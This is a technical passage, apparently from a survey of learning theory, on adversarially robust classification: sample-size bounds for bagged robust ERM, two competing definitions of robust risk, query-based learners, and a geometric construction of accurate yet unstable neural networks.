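In the class on which proper learners fail, no two classifiers wrongly output 0 at the same point. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from this class therefore outputs 1 everywhere and has zero robust risk. Each of the three may fail on a third of the inputs, but they fail at different perturbations.

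Montasser's 2026 preprint extends this observation to every class with finite VC dimension. Let h_S be the classifier that RERM returns for the sample S, and compare two quantities, both of which are averages over a new example (x, y):

- for a single classifier, the average over S of max 1[h_S(z) ≠ y], with the maximum over z in U(x);
- for a vote, the maximum over z in U(x) of P[h_S(z) ≠ y], with the probability over S.

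An adversary facing a single classifier chooses z after seeing h_S, and for some classes the resulting error does not approach zero, however large the sample. An adversary facing a vote needs one z that fools many of the classifiers at once. The resulting error is then always small, at most about d/m up to a logarithmic factor in the realizable setting.

To see why, suppose the adversary had to choose one perturbation φ(x) for each input x before training. Replacing every x with φ(x) would give an ordinary learning problem whose VC dimension is at most d. In the realizable setting, RERM makes no robust errors on its training sample, so it makes none at the points φ(x), and the ordinary bounds apply. Now let φ(x) be the perturbation that fools the largest share of the classifiers RERM produces across all possible samples. This choice depends on D and on the RERM rule, but not on any particular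 sample, so the bounds still apply. Montasser concludes that the probability of drawing an input with a perturbation that fools at least a share θ of the classifiers is at most a constant times d/(θ²m).

### The first general guarantee

The 2019 paper already contained a voting learner that works for every class with finite d and every U. Its sample size depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which exchanges the roles of inputs and classifiers. d* is the largest number of classifiers in H for which every possible pattern of outputs occurs at some input. It is always less than 2^(d+1), and it equals 2^(d+1) − 1 for some classes. For linear classifiers d* is about as large as d, and for feed-forward networks with threshold units it is at most polynomial in d.

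The learner runs RERM on small subsets of the sample, each with about d examples, and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting. Boosting adds classifiers one at a time, giving more weight to the perturbed examples that earlier ones got wrong, until their combined vote is correct on every perturbation of every sample input. The learner then selects about d* of these classifiers whose vote is still correct on all of those perturbations.

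The final vote depends on only s examples, where s is about d·d*. The remaining m − s examples played no part in building it and therefore serve as a test, which it passes without a robust error. Montasser and colleagues used a standard compression argument to turn this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is at most

(s ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − s).

The sample size is therefore about d·d*/ε in the realizable setting, and d·d*/ε² in the agnostic setting, up to logarithmic factors.

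Every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also robustly learnable, but the bound on the number of training examples needed can be very large. It grows with d·d*, where d is the VC dimension of the class and d* is its dual VC dimension. For d = 20, d* can be as large as 2,097,151, which makes d·d* about 42 million. The learner also needs on the order of m^d runs of robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), where m is the number of training examples, and that is far more than anyone could carry out.

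### Learning with tolerance

One way to avoid the exponential dependence on d was to relax the target. In tolerant learning, the adversary may move an input by ρ, but the learner competes with the best classifier against a stronger adversary, who may move it by (1 + γ)ρ. Writing V(x) for the larger ball, the learner must achieve

R_U(ĥ) ≤ inf R_V(h) + ε, where the infimum runs over all h in H.

The benchmark is weaker than before, because a network that withstands changes of size ρ may fail at 1.1ρ.

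*Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) obtained sample sizes that grow almost linearly with d and also increase with ln(1 + 1/γ) and the doubling dimension, which is of order n for ordinary n-dimensional space. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) showed that a variant of RERM, which is a proper learner, suffices for classes that meet a regularity condition, such as bounded linear classifiers. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, removed this condition using an "almost proper" learner, whose output resembles a member of H. Hanneke and Shaeiri attribute to the same work a proof that, even with tolerance, proper learning can fail for a class with d = 1.

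The sample size in these bounds contains a term of about d·n·ln(1 + 1/γ). The factor n·ln(1 + 1/γ) is roughly the logarithm of the number of balls of radius γρ needed to cover a ball of radius ρ, so it resembles log k for finite perturbation sets. For CIFAR-10 images, where n = 3,072, the factor is about 7,400 when γ = 0.1. The two 2026 preprints removed both this factor and the tolerance.

### Bagging with a linear sample

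Bagging is a method that Breiman introduced in 1996. It trains many classifiers on random resamples of the same data and takes their majority vote. Montasser's preprint, from August 2026, applies it to RERM in three steps:

1. Choose a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1, and draw t examples with replacement from the first t examples of the sample.
2. Run RERM on this resample, and repeat both steps about d* + ln(1/δ) times.
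3. Output the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

In the realizable setting, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk of the vote is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/m. A sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε therefore suffices for robust risk ε, the same as for ordinary learning. The dual dimension d* no longer affects the number of examples, only the number of RERM runs. These runs can be done in parallel, whereas boosting trains its classifiers one after another.

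In ordinary realizable learning, a vote of three independently trained ERM classifiers achieves the optimal rate. Montasser proved that no fixed number of runs is enough for robust learning in general. For any d and any sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls to RERM can fail. On some distribution, its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even though the class contains a perfect classifier.

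In the proof, the learner can access H only through these calls to RERM. The proof uses so many candidate classifiers that RERM is unlikely to return the perfect one. If RERM has returned fewer than d* classifiers, each of them gives equal labels to some pair of points that the perfect classifier labels oppositely, and the pair is the same for all of them. The learner has almost no information about which point should have label 1, so whatever it outputs at the two points, it is wrong about half the time. More examples do not help.

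For d = 20, the learner may need 2,097,151 runs of RERM. The lower bound does not apply to algorithms that exploit known structure of H, and it is much smaller for classes with a small d*.

### At most 60d mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri published their preprint in September 2026. They report that they had found their results independently before Montasser's appeared. Their method, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset of the sample and takes the majority vote of the resulting 2^m classifiers. This is equivalent to keeping each example with probability 1/2 and averaging over all outcomes.

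The proof for the realizable setting counts leave-one-out mistakes. Example i counts as a mistake if the vote built from the other m − 1 examples misclassifies some perturbation of x_i. The claim is that the number of mistakes q is at most 60d, regardless of the sample size m, for every sample on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors.

For each of the q examples, let z_i be a perturbation in U(x_i) at which the vote is wrong. RERM makes no robust errors on its training examples, so when it is trained on a subset containing example i, the resulting classifier is right at z_i. Among the subsets that omit example i, at least half produce a classifier that is wrong at z_i, because the majority vote over those subsets is wrong there.

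*Many subsets make many errors.* Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of those give an error at z_i. Each z_i therefore fools at least a quarter of the 2^m classifiers, so the average classifier is wrong at q/4 or more of the points. No classifier is wrong at more than q points. If g is the share of classifiers that are wrong at q/5 points or more, then

q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5,

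which gives g ≥ 1/16. At least 2^m/16 subsets thus produce a classifier with q/5 or more errors.

*Few subsets can share one pattern of errors.* The classifiers all belong to H, so the growth-function bound limits how many different patterns of right and wrong they can produce on the q points. For q > d there are at most (eq/d)^d patterns. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets. But a subset that leads to an error at z_i cannot contain example i. All the subsets with this pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples, and only 2^(m−q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

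2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q, while the right side grows only like a power of q. At q = 60d the left side is 4096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, which is smaller for every d ≥ 1. The inequality therefore fails at q = 60d, and it fails for all larger q, so q is at most 60d.

This proof uses the perturbation sets only to choose the points z_i, one for each example. The sets' size and shape have no effect, so the proof avoids d_U, which depends on all the points of U(x) at once.

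### From the count to a guarantee

A bound on the robust risk comes from drawing m + 1 examples, training on m of them and testing on the last. Each of the m + 1 examples is equally likely to be the last, so the expected robust risk equals the expected fraction of leave-one-out mistakes, which is at most 60d/(m + 1).

This bound holds on average over samples. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a vote from each initial segment of the sample containing between m/4 and m − 1 examples, then take a majority vote of these votes. The robust risk is then at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/m, as in Montasser's theorem.

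Running RERM on all 2^m subsets is infeasible, but it is enough to run it on a number of random subsets proportional to d* + ln(m/δ) for each stretch of the sample. Montasser's algorithm needs fewer runs, only about d* in total, because it draws the stretches at random too.

In the agnostic setting the proof needs a change, because even the best classifier in H may have robust errors on its training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the share of classifiers that output 1 as a score, instead of rounding it at 1/2. They average the scores from the initial stretches that contain between one third and two thirds of the sample, and use the last third to choose the threshold above which the final classifier outputs 1. If R* is the lowest robust risk in H, the result satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

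R_U(ĥ) ≤ R* + C(√(R*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m)

for a constant C that does not depend on the class, the distribution or U. The corresponding sample size is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², again as in ordinary learning. When R* is close to zero, the square root nearly vanishes and the faster realizable rate returns. Montasser's agnostic bound, which he derives from the realizable one by an older reduction, has an additional factor of ln² m under the square root.

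For some classes, a single member of H can replace the majority vote. The projection number of a class is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of its members, some member of the class agrees with the collection's majority vote wherever less than a fraction 1/k of the collection dissents. If this number is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a proper robust learner with a sample size of order (k·d·ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting.

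The two general rates cover the case U(x) = {x}, where robust learning is ordinary learning, so no learner can improve on them by more than a constant factor for all U. In this worst-case sense, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, but it can need many more on a particular kind of data, as Schmidt and colleagues showed for Gaussian data. The realizable result has two independent proofs that use different methods, whereas only Hanneke and Shaeiri have proved the agnostic rate without the logarithmic factor. Both works are recent preprints, but the counting argument is short enough to check by hand.

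For a fixed U, d examples may be far more than necessary. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme case in which H contains all functions on an infinite set, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the adversary may replace any input with any other. Only a constant classifier can have zero robust risk, so in the realizable setting one example is enough to identify the right classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning* introduced a dimension that determines learnability for each pair of H and U. Montasser proved the conjecture that this dimension is at most a constant times d, but there is still no sharp formula for the sample size at a given U.

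### What the theorems take as given

The learner must know U in advance. A defence against changes of up to ρ in each pixel gives no guarantee against rotations or slightly larger changes. Montasser's *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) also studies learners that do not know U but can query a perfect attacker, which returns a successful perturbation whenever one exists. The 2026 preprint reduces the number of queries to a polynomial in d and d* times the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that receives examples one by one. That dimension is infinite even for thresholds on the real line, so the bound is useless for networks with real-valued weights.

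Both methods also require an exact RERM. The counting proof relies on this to assume that a classifier is correct on every perturbation of every example it was trained on. Adversarial training may miss some harmful perturbations. A network trained on a subset that contains example i can then still make an error at z_i, and the theorems do not cover such a network. Even checking whether a given network makes a robust error on one training example can be computationally hard.

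The benchmark is the best classifier in H, as in ordinary agnostic learning. The theorems do not establish that an architecture contains a robust network. If it contains none, the learner can meet its target and still have high robust risk.

### What they imply for networks

Suppose a network class has a VC dimension of d = 1,000,000, which is optimistic for a ReLU architecture with a million parameters. For the m = 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound on the expected robust risk, 60d/(m + 1), is about 1,200. The bound stays vacuous until the sample reaches 60 million examples, and lowering it to 0.05 takes 1.2 billion.

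A sharper proof might replace 60 by a smaller constant, but the problem would remain because a guarantee for every U includes ordinary learning. The class shatters a set of a million points, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to ordinary learning from any sample of up to 500,000 examples. Robustness adds nothing to the worst-case sample size partly because that size is already so large.

The number of networks is another obstacle. If d* were also around a million, the vote would need on the order of a million networks, each from an exact RERM run. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose combining just a few adversarially trained networks in a similar way, and ask whether this could reduce robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust loss on the training data but worsens performance on new perturbed inputs. The theorems give a reason to try this, but their guarantees don't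 cover a small vote of approximately trained networks.

Even with enough data and exact training, the output would be a vote of many networks. Its robust risk would be bounded, but it would have no certificate at any input, so we would still have to verify whether the vote is constant around a particular scan.

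## Which label is correct after the input is changed

The theorems on robust learning compare the classifier's output on a changed input with the label of the original input. This makes sense if the change doesn't affect the correct label, but even small changes sometimes do. Gourdeau points out that altering a few pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. A classifier that still outputs "3" is then wrong, even though its output matches the original label.

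### Two definitions of robust risk

Suppose that a target function c gives the correct label of every possible input, including inputs that the distribution D never produces. There are then two ways to count errors on changed inputs:

- constant-in-the-ball risk, which is the robust risk used so far: R_C(h, c) = P[there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ c(x)];
- exact-in-the-ball risk: R_E(h, c) = P[there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ c(z)].

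Most of the theory that compares them uses inputs made of n bits and an adversary who can flip at most ρ bits. U(x) then contains every string that differs from x in at most ρ places.

One of the two risks can be 0 while the other is 1. Let D produce the strings 00000 and 11111 with equal probability, let the correct label be the first bit, and let ρ = 1. A classifier that outputs the majority of the five bits is right on both strings, and no single flip changes its output, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 0. But flipping the first bit changes the correct label and not the majority, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 1. The target function itself has an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0 because it is never wrong, and a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 because flipping the first bit changes its output.

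Parity functions behave like this on every distribution. A parity function outputs 1 if the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd, so flipping any chosen bit changes the label. The true parity function therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1. If all strings are equally likely, the rule "always output 0" has a risk of 1/2, so a learner that minimises this risk will choose that rule over the true parity function.

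The same can happen with functions that change less often. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 if k chosen bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Gourdeau calculates that under the uniform distribution, with one bit flip allowed, the true conjunction has a constant-in-the-ball risk of (k + 1)/2^k, while "always output 0" has a risk of 1/2^k. For k = 3, the risks are 1/2 and 1/8.

### Two bits that always agree

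The target function always has zero exact-in-the-ball risk, but this risk depends on labels that the sample may not contain. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows how serious this is using a very simple class, the dictators, each of which copies one bit of its input. Let c₁ copy the first bit and c₂ the second, and let D produce only strings whose first two bits are equal, with the remaining bits set by fair coin flips.

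On every string that D produces, c₁ and c₂ give the same label, so a learner can't tell from any sample, however large, which of them is the target. This doesn't matter for ordinary learning, because both functions have zero risk. But if an adversary flips the first bit of x, the first two bits of the new string z differ, so c₁(z) ≠ c₂(z).

Whatever classifier h the learner chooses, h(z) must differ from c₁(z) or from c₂(z), because there are only two labels. This is true for every x, so

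R_E(h, c₁) + R_E(h, c₂) ≥ 1.

The sample looks the same under both targets, so the learner behaves the same way under both. For at least one target, its expected exact-in-the-ball risk is at least 1/2. The risk for that target therefore exceeds 1/4 with probability at least 1/3, and more data does not reduce either number. The same holds for improper learners, because the argument puts no restriction on h.

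### Only trivial classes survive

The inequality is a case of a general lemma, a triangle inequality for the exact-in-the-ball risk. For any distribution and any functions c₁, c₂ and h,

R_E(c₁, c₂) ≤ R_E(h, c₁) + R_E(h, c₂).

If c₁ and c₂ disagree at some z in U(x), then h is wrong at z for one of them. So a learner fails whenever two possible targets agree on the sample but have a large exact-in-the-ball risk with respect to each other.

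Gourdeau and colleagues proved that almost every class contains such a pair. They call a class trivial if, for each input length, it has at most two functions and these differ on every input, as "always 0" and "always 1" do. One labelled example is enough to identify the target in a trivial class. They showed that a class is efficiently robustly learnable for every distribution if and only if it is trivial, even when the adversary can flip only one bit.

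A non-trivial class contains two functions c₁ and c₂ that agree on one input and disagree on another. A path from the first input to the second that flips one bit at a time must pass from some string z where they agree to a neighbour z′ where they disagree. If D produces only z, every training example is the same and fits both targets, but flipping one bit turns z into z′. The argument for dictators then applies.

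A distribution that produces a single string is artificial, so the published proof uses one that gives every string some probability. Each bit that affects c₁ or c₂ independently equals the corresponding bit of z with probability 1 − η, and the remaining bits are fair coin flips. With 100 relevant bits and η equal to one in a billion, a sample of a million examples is consistent with both targets with probability at least 0.90. The learner's expected risk, averaged over the two targets, is then at least 0.45. A larger sample can separate the two functions, but for any sample size fixed in advance, the same risk bound holds if η is small enough.

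The theorem applies to learners that receive only random labelled examples, including improper learners and learners with unlimited computing time. Its definition of efficiency requires the sample size to be polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, but the single-string distribution shows that the result holds without this requirement. Gourdeau and colleagues add that a similar argument works for real-valued inputs. Any useful class of neural networks is non-trivial.

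### Why this does not contradict the positive theorems

The guarantees of Hanneke, Shaeiri and Montasser also cover every distribution, but they use the constant-in-the-ball risk, which applies a training example's label to all of U(x). In the dictator example, c₁ and c₂ agree on all the data, so a classifier's constant-in-the-ball risk is the same whichever of them is the target, and the learner doesn't need to tell them apart. The journal version of the paper by Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2021) notes that earlier proofs of robust learnability add perturbed inputs to the sample and give them the original labels. Some of those labels would be wrong under the exact-in-the-ball definition.

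The positive theorems hold for the dictator example, but they guarantee very little there. Suppose that the shared value of the first two bits is a fair coin flip. Pair each string that starts with 00 with the string that starts with 11 and has the same remaining bits. Both are one flip away from the string that starts with 01 and has those same remaining bits. A classifier gives that string only one label, which is wrong for one member of the pair. Since the two members are equally likely, every classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of at least 1/2.

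The lowest risk in the class of dictators is 1, because flipping the input bit that a dictator outputs always changes its output. The agnostic guarantee therefore bounds the risk only by 1 + ε, which is trivial because risk can't exceed 1. If the class also contains the two constant functions, the lowest risk falls to 1/2, and a learner can match it without any data by always predicting 0.

The realizable setting avoids this problem because it requires a classifier with zero constant-in-the-ball risk, which can exist only if inputs with different labels have perturbation sets that don't overlap. The five-bit example meets this condition, since 00000 and 11111 are far apart. A robust learner may then return the majority rule, which has zero constant-in-the-ball risk but, under the other definition, makes an error within one flip of every input.

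The two definitions give the same formula for the risk if the true label is constant throughout U(x) for every x that D can produce. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this condition truth proximity. Under it, the positive theorems apply to both definitions, and the impossibility proof fails. In that proof, c₁ and c₂ agree at z and disagree at z′, so one of them changes its label between z and z′. Truth proximity rules that function out as the target, which the sample could not do.

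### Letting the learner ask questions

The learner can also get this information through membership queries, in which it chooses an input and receives the correct label. In the dictator example, one query is enough. The learner flips the first bit of any training string and queries the new label. Monotone conjunctions take n queries. The learner starts with the string of all ones, which always has label 1, and checks whether the label changes when each bit alone is set to 0. This identifies the target exactly, so the learner's exact-in-the-ball risk is 0 for every ρ.

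Membership queries require somebody who can label any input. When Baum and Lang tried them on handwritten characters in 1992, the algorithm often generated inputs that looked meaningless to the people labeling them. Awasthi and colleagues therefore proposed local membership queries, which must stay within a distance λ of a training example.

Local queries also solve the dictator problem, but Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, found that these queries help much less with conjunctions that require each chosen bit to have a particular value, 1 or 0. Under the uniform distribution, 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) local queries together are not enough to learn this class robustly, whatever λ is. For a given set of 2ρ bits there are 2^(2ρ) such conjunctions, and each input satisfies exactly one of them. Nearly all answers are therefore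 0, and each 0 rules out only one candidate.

The 2022 paper then introduces a stronger kind of question, the local equivalence query. The learner submits its current classifier h and a training input x. The reply either confirms that h agrees with the target everywhere within distance λ of x or gives a point where they differ.

Whether learning is possible depends on the query radius λ. If λ is smaller than ρ, learning remains impossible even for monotone conjunctions. Suppose D produces only the string of all zeros, and the target requires either the first ρ bits or the first ρ + 1 bits to be 1. Both candidates output 0 on every string within λ flips of the all-zeros string, so no query can distinguish them, but their outputs differ once an adversary flips the first ρ bits.

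If λ = ρ, conjunctions are robustly learnable for every distribution. The learner starts with the strictest rule, which requires each bit to be both 1 and 0 and so never outputs 1. Whenever it receives an input with true label 1, it deletes the requirements that this input violates. Its rule is always at least as strict as the target, so every counterexample has true label 1 and removes at least one of the 2n requirements. Once a query finds no counterexample for a training example, later deletions cannot create one. With m training examples, the learner therefore needs at most m + 2n queries. For n = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 2,290 examples and 2,490 queries are enough.

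This does not extend directly to linear classifiers on real-valued inputs. The number of examples stays finite, but the number of queries has no upper limit because the replies can get closer and closer to the boundary between the two labels. Gourdeau obtains finite bounds by limiting the adversary's precision.

No such oracle exists in practice. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest approximating it with an adversary that finds points near x where h is wrong, which would be a form of adversarial training. This would still require knowing the correct labels of those points, whereas ordinary adversarial training reuses the label of x.

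### Smooth distributions and the log n threshold

A learner that has only random examples needs a restriction on D. Gourdeau and colleagues use log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit of a string changes its probability by at most a constant factor α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. This restriction excludes the distribution in the dictator example, where flipping the first bit of a string with positive probability gives a string with probability zero.

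Under such a distribution, two parity functions that depend on different sets of bits disagree with probability at least 1/(1 + α). A proper learner whose ordinary error is below this value must therefore have found the true parity function, so it is also right on every perturbed input. For other classes, a small ordinary error may not ensure a small error on perturbed inputs. Diochnos and colleagues showed that if a classifier errs on 1% of uniformly distributed n-bit strings, an adversary who can flip about 1.17√n bits (117 when n = 10,000) raises its exact-in-the-ball risk to 50%.

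Learning monotone conjunctions against an adversary that can flip ρ bits requires a sample size that grows exponentially with ρ, even under the uniform distribution. Consider two conjunctions, each of 2ρ bits, with no bits in common. Each outputs 1 on a fraction 2^(−2ρ) of all strings, so a sample much smaller than 2^(2ρ) will probably contain only examples labelled 0 and fit both conjunctions. Yet in at least half of all strings, ρ or more of the second conjunction's bits are already 1. The adversary can flip the rest, which makes the second conjunction output 1 and nearly always leaves the first at 0.

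With ρ = 10, each conjunction outputs 1 on about one string in a million, so the rule "always output 0" has an ordinary risk of about one in a million. A sample of 100,000 strings fits both conjunctions with probability about 0.83, so by the triangle inequality the learner's expected exact-in-the-ball risk, averaged over the two targets, is at least 0.2.

If ρ is log₂ n, however, 2^(2ρ) is only n², which is a polynomial sample size. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that monotone conjunctions are efficiently learnable when ρ grows no faster than log n, for any log-Lipschitz distribution with a fixed α. The ordinary learning algorithm is sufficient. If the target has few bits, strings with label 1 are common enough for the algorithm to identify it exactly. If the target has many bits, a typical string has so many zeros among them that the adversary cannot change them all, and both the target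 and the learned rule output 0 throughout U(x). The threshold is log n because the sample size must be polynomial. With larger samples, the learner can withstand more flips.

The thesis extends the positive result to decision lists, which are chains of if–then–else rules, but leaves the threshold for linear classifiers open. The lower bounds also hold for any larger class, including neural networks, since a single unit of a network can compute any conjunction.

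### The case for each definition

The constant-in-the-ball risk is much easier to work with because it uses only the labels in the sample, and it still makes sense when the same input can have different correct labels. It suits problems in which the categories are well separated. Gourdeau's example is the photographs of CIFAR-10, where no small change turns a boat into a dog. It also suits scans if changes of up to ρ per pixel cannot create or remove an abnormality.

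Diochnos and colleagues recommend the exact-in-the-ball risk as the general default because it counts a perturbation only when the classifier is wrong about the changed input. It is the better choice when many inputs lie close to the boundary between categories, since a classifier that keeps the same label across that boundary makes a mistake. But measuring it, even on the training sample, requires the correct label of every input in U(x).

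In 2019 Gourdeau and colleagues favoured the exact-in-the-ball definition on principle. In the journal version they give a more modest reason, that researchers understand it less well. The thesis concludes that the choice should depend on the problem, which is more convincing because neither definition suits both the boats and the handwritten digits. The thesis also mentions a compromise by Suggala and colleagues, which counts a perturbation only if it changes the classifier's output but not the true label.

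In the five-bit example, the majority rule would receive a valid certificate at both 00000 and 11111, although one flip from either input makes it wrong. Even when the classifier labels x correctly, a certificate proves that it is right throughout U(x) only if the true label is the same for every input in U(x).

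## Accurate networks that are unstable on nearly half their data

A network can classify every example in a large training set and a large test set correctly and still be unstable, even when small changes never alter the correct label and the architecture contains a network with zero robust risk. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues proved this in 2023 by constructing data on which a network makes no errors on unaltered inputs, although arbitrarily small perturbations change its output on nearly half of them. Another network with the same architecture also makes no errors on these inputs and is stable on all the data.

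The proof is elementary geometry, and inputs of four numbers are enough to show how it works.

### A cube inside a sphere

The points (±0.5, ±0.5, ±0.5, ±0.5) are the 16 vertices of a four-dimensional cube. Each is at distance 1 from the origin, because 4 × 0.5² = 1, so the cube fits inside the unit sphere and touches it only at the vertices. For inputs of n numbers, the corresponding cube has 2^n vertices with coordinates ±1/√n.

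The distribution D produces two kinds of input with equal probability:

- a vertex of the cube, with each vertex equally likely, which has label 1;
- a point on the sphere with at least one coordinate above 0.75 or below −0.75, which has label 0.

The value 0.75 is (1 + η)/√n with η = 0.5, where η determines the gap between the two categories. Here η can be anything between 0 and √n − 1 = 1, since a larger η would leave no room on the sphere for the second category. Inputs with different labels always differ by more than 0.25 in some coordinate, so the categories are well separated.

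The label-0 inputs can be distributed in any way over their part of the sphere, and can even all be the single point (1, 0, 0, 0). The theorem therefore covers infinitely many distributions, but all of them put the label-1 inputs at the vertices.

### A network whose boundary is the cube

The first network has eight hidden units, two for each coordinate. With ReLU units, they compute

max(0, x_i − 0.5) and max(0, −x_i − 0.5), for i = 1, 2, 3, 4.

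The first unit of each pair is positive only if x_i is above 0.5, and the second only if x_i is below −0.5. The network sums the eight values into a score s(x). It outputs 1 if s(x) = 0 and 0 if s(x) is positive, so it outputs 1 on the cube, including its surface, and 0 everywhere else. The proof also works for other units that are flat up to some point and then increase. A deeper network can pass the score through its remaining layers.

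All label-1 inputs lie inside the cube and all label-0 inputs lie outside it, so the network's risk and its empirical risk on every sample are both zero.

A small perturbation of the vertex (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) moves it outside the cube, and changes the output from 1 to 0, exactly when at least one of the perturbation's four coordinates is positive. If the perturbation is drawn uniformly from a small ball, all 16 combinations of signs are equally likely. Only one of them has no positive coordinate, so the output changes with probability 15/16. By symmetry, the same is true at every other vertex.

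For an unstable input of n numbers, a random perturbation from the ball changes the output with probability 1 − 2^(−n). At n = 20, fewer than one random perturbation in a million leaves the output unchanged. The probability is the same whether the ball's radius is 0.1 or a billionth.

A single perturbation with no zero coordinates also changes the output at 15 of the 16 vertices. The exception is the vertex where it moves every coordinate inwards.

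The label-0 inputs are more than 0.25 away from the cube, so small perturbations do not affect them. The number of unstable inputs in a sample is therefore the number with label 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − e^(−2q²m), at least (1/2 − q)m of the m training and test examples have label 1. For m = 1,000 and q = 0.05, at least 450 examples are unstable with probability at least 0.993.

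The share of unstable inputs is close to one half only because D gives the two labels equal probability. If 90% of the inputs were vertices, about 90% would be unstable.

The network has an ordinary risk of 0, but its constant-in-the-ball robust risk is 0.5 under perturbations of length at most ρ, for any ρ between 0 and 0.25. D produces no inputs just outside the cube, so the data do not determine the correct label there. If the true rule were "1 on the cube, 0 outside it", every change in the network's output would be correct, and its exact-in-the-ball risk would be 0.

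### Moving the boundary outwards

The second network has the same eight units with 0.5 replaced by 0.625, or (1 + η/2)/√n in general. Its boundary is a larger cube, halfway between the vertices at 0.5 and the limit of 0.75 for label-0 inputs. Every label-1 input is 0.125 inside the boundary, and every label-0 input is more than 0.125 outside it. No perturbation shorter than 0.125 changes the output for any input that D can produce, so the robust risk is zero for every ρ below 0.125.

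The two networks agree on all data D can produce, so ERM may return either one, and testing on more unaltered inputs cannot distinguish them. RERM would reject the first network as soon as the sample contained a vertex.

The radius of 0.125 is not especially small for data of length 1, and the gap can be even wider for longer inputs. The stable radius is η/(2√n), and η can be almost √n − 1, so the radius can approach 0.5 for large n. The first network remains unstable to arbitrarily small perturbations however wide the gap is.

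### Why small weights do not help

Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the training loss, hoping to get a smoother function. The theorem's second part shows that this penalty does not rule out the unstable network.

Multiplying everything inside the hidden units by a positive number κ turns the first unit into max(0, κx_i − 0.5κ). The score becomes κ times as large but is zero at the same points, so the output does not change anywhere. The same is true of the second network, whose constants become 0.625κ. The two networks now have identical weights, and their constants differ by 0.125κ, which is 0.000125 when κ = 0.001 and 125 when κ = 1,000. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a stable and an unstable network can have parameters that are arbitrarily close together or arbitrarily far apart.

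| | Boundary at 0.5 | Boundary at 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on any sample from D | 0 | 0 |
| Size of each hidden weight | κ | κ |
| Size of each hidden constant | 0.5κ | 0.625κ |
| Sum of squares in the hidden layer | 10κ² | 11.125κ² |
| Lipschitz constant of the score | 2κ | 2κ |
| Robust risk for ρ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both networks can meet any limit on the size of their weights if κ is small enough. If the penalty includes the constants, it is slightly lower for the unstable network at equal κ.

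The parameters of the two networks in the example are close only because a small κ makes all of them small. If we rescale the hidden weights to 1, the constants differ by 0.125 for any κ. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that robustness depends only on the direction of the parameter vector in a homogeneous network, where multiplying all the parameters by a positive number multiplies the output by a power of that number.

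The Lipschitz constant in the table is the largest possible ratio of the change in the score to the length of the change in the input. Limiting it is a common way to make networks more stable. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) gives a stability guarantee that combines this constant with a margin in the network's output. If a single score s has Lipschitz constant L and s(x) is at distance γ from the threshold, no perturbation of x shorter than γ/L can change the thresholded output.

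At the vertices, the first network's score is at the threshold, so γ = 0 and the guaranteed radius is 0 however small L is. The second network's score is also 0 throughout its cube, so its guaranteed radius at the vertices is 0 too, even though that network is stable there. A Lipschitz constant for the score therefore does not distinguish the two networks, even when combined with the margin.

A small change to the design fixes this. The network keeps its hidden units at 0.5 but outputs 1 whenever the score is at most 0.125κ. The margin at each vertex is then 0.125κ and the Lipschitz constant is 2κ, so the guarantee covers every perturbation shorter than 0.0625, whatever the scale κ. A useful stability measure must be independent of κ, which weight norms alone are not.

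This conclusion does not depend on how training works. A rule based only on the errors on unaltered inputs and the size of the weights cannot certify stability, because it would have to rate the unstable network as highly as the stable one, or even higher.

### Each stable network fails on other data

The second network is stable because its boundary suits D. The third part of the theorem begins by moving the data instead of the boundary. Let the label-1 inputs be the vertices of the larger cube, with coordinates ±0.625, and leave the label-0 inputs where they were. The second network still classifies every input correctly, but now its own boundary passes through the label-1 inputs. It fails on them exactly as the first network failed on the original data, with probability 15/16 under small random perturbations. (The gap between the categories shrinks to 0.125, but moving the label-0 inputs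 to points with a coordinate beyond ±0.875 restores it to 0.25.)

Part of this result holds for every classifier that uses both labels. Such a classifier has a boundary, and a distribution can place inputs on it or as close to it as desired, so no such classifier is stable on every distribution that it classifies correctly. The cube example also shows that the failures can affect nearly half the data and that almost any small perturbation causes them.

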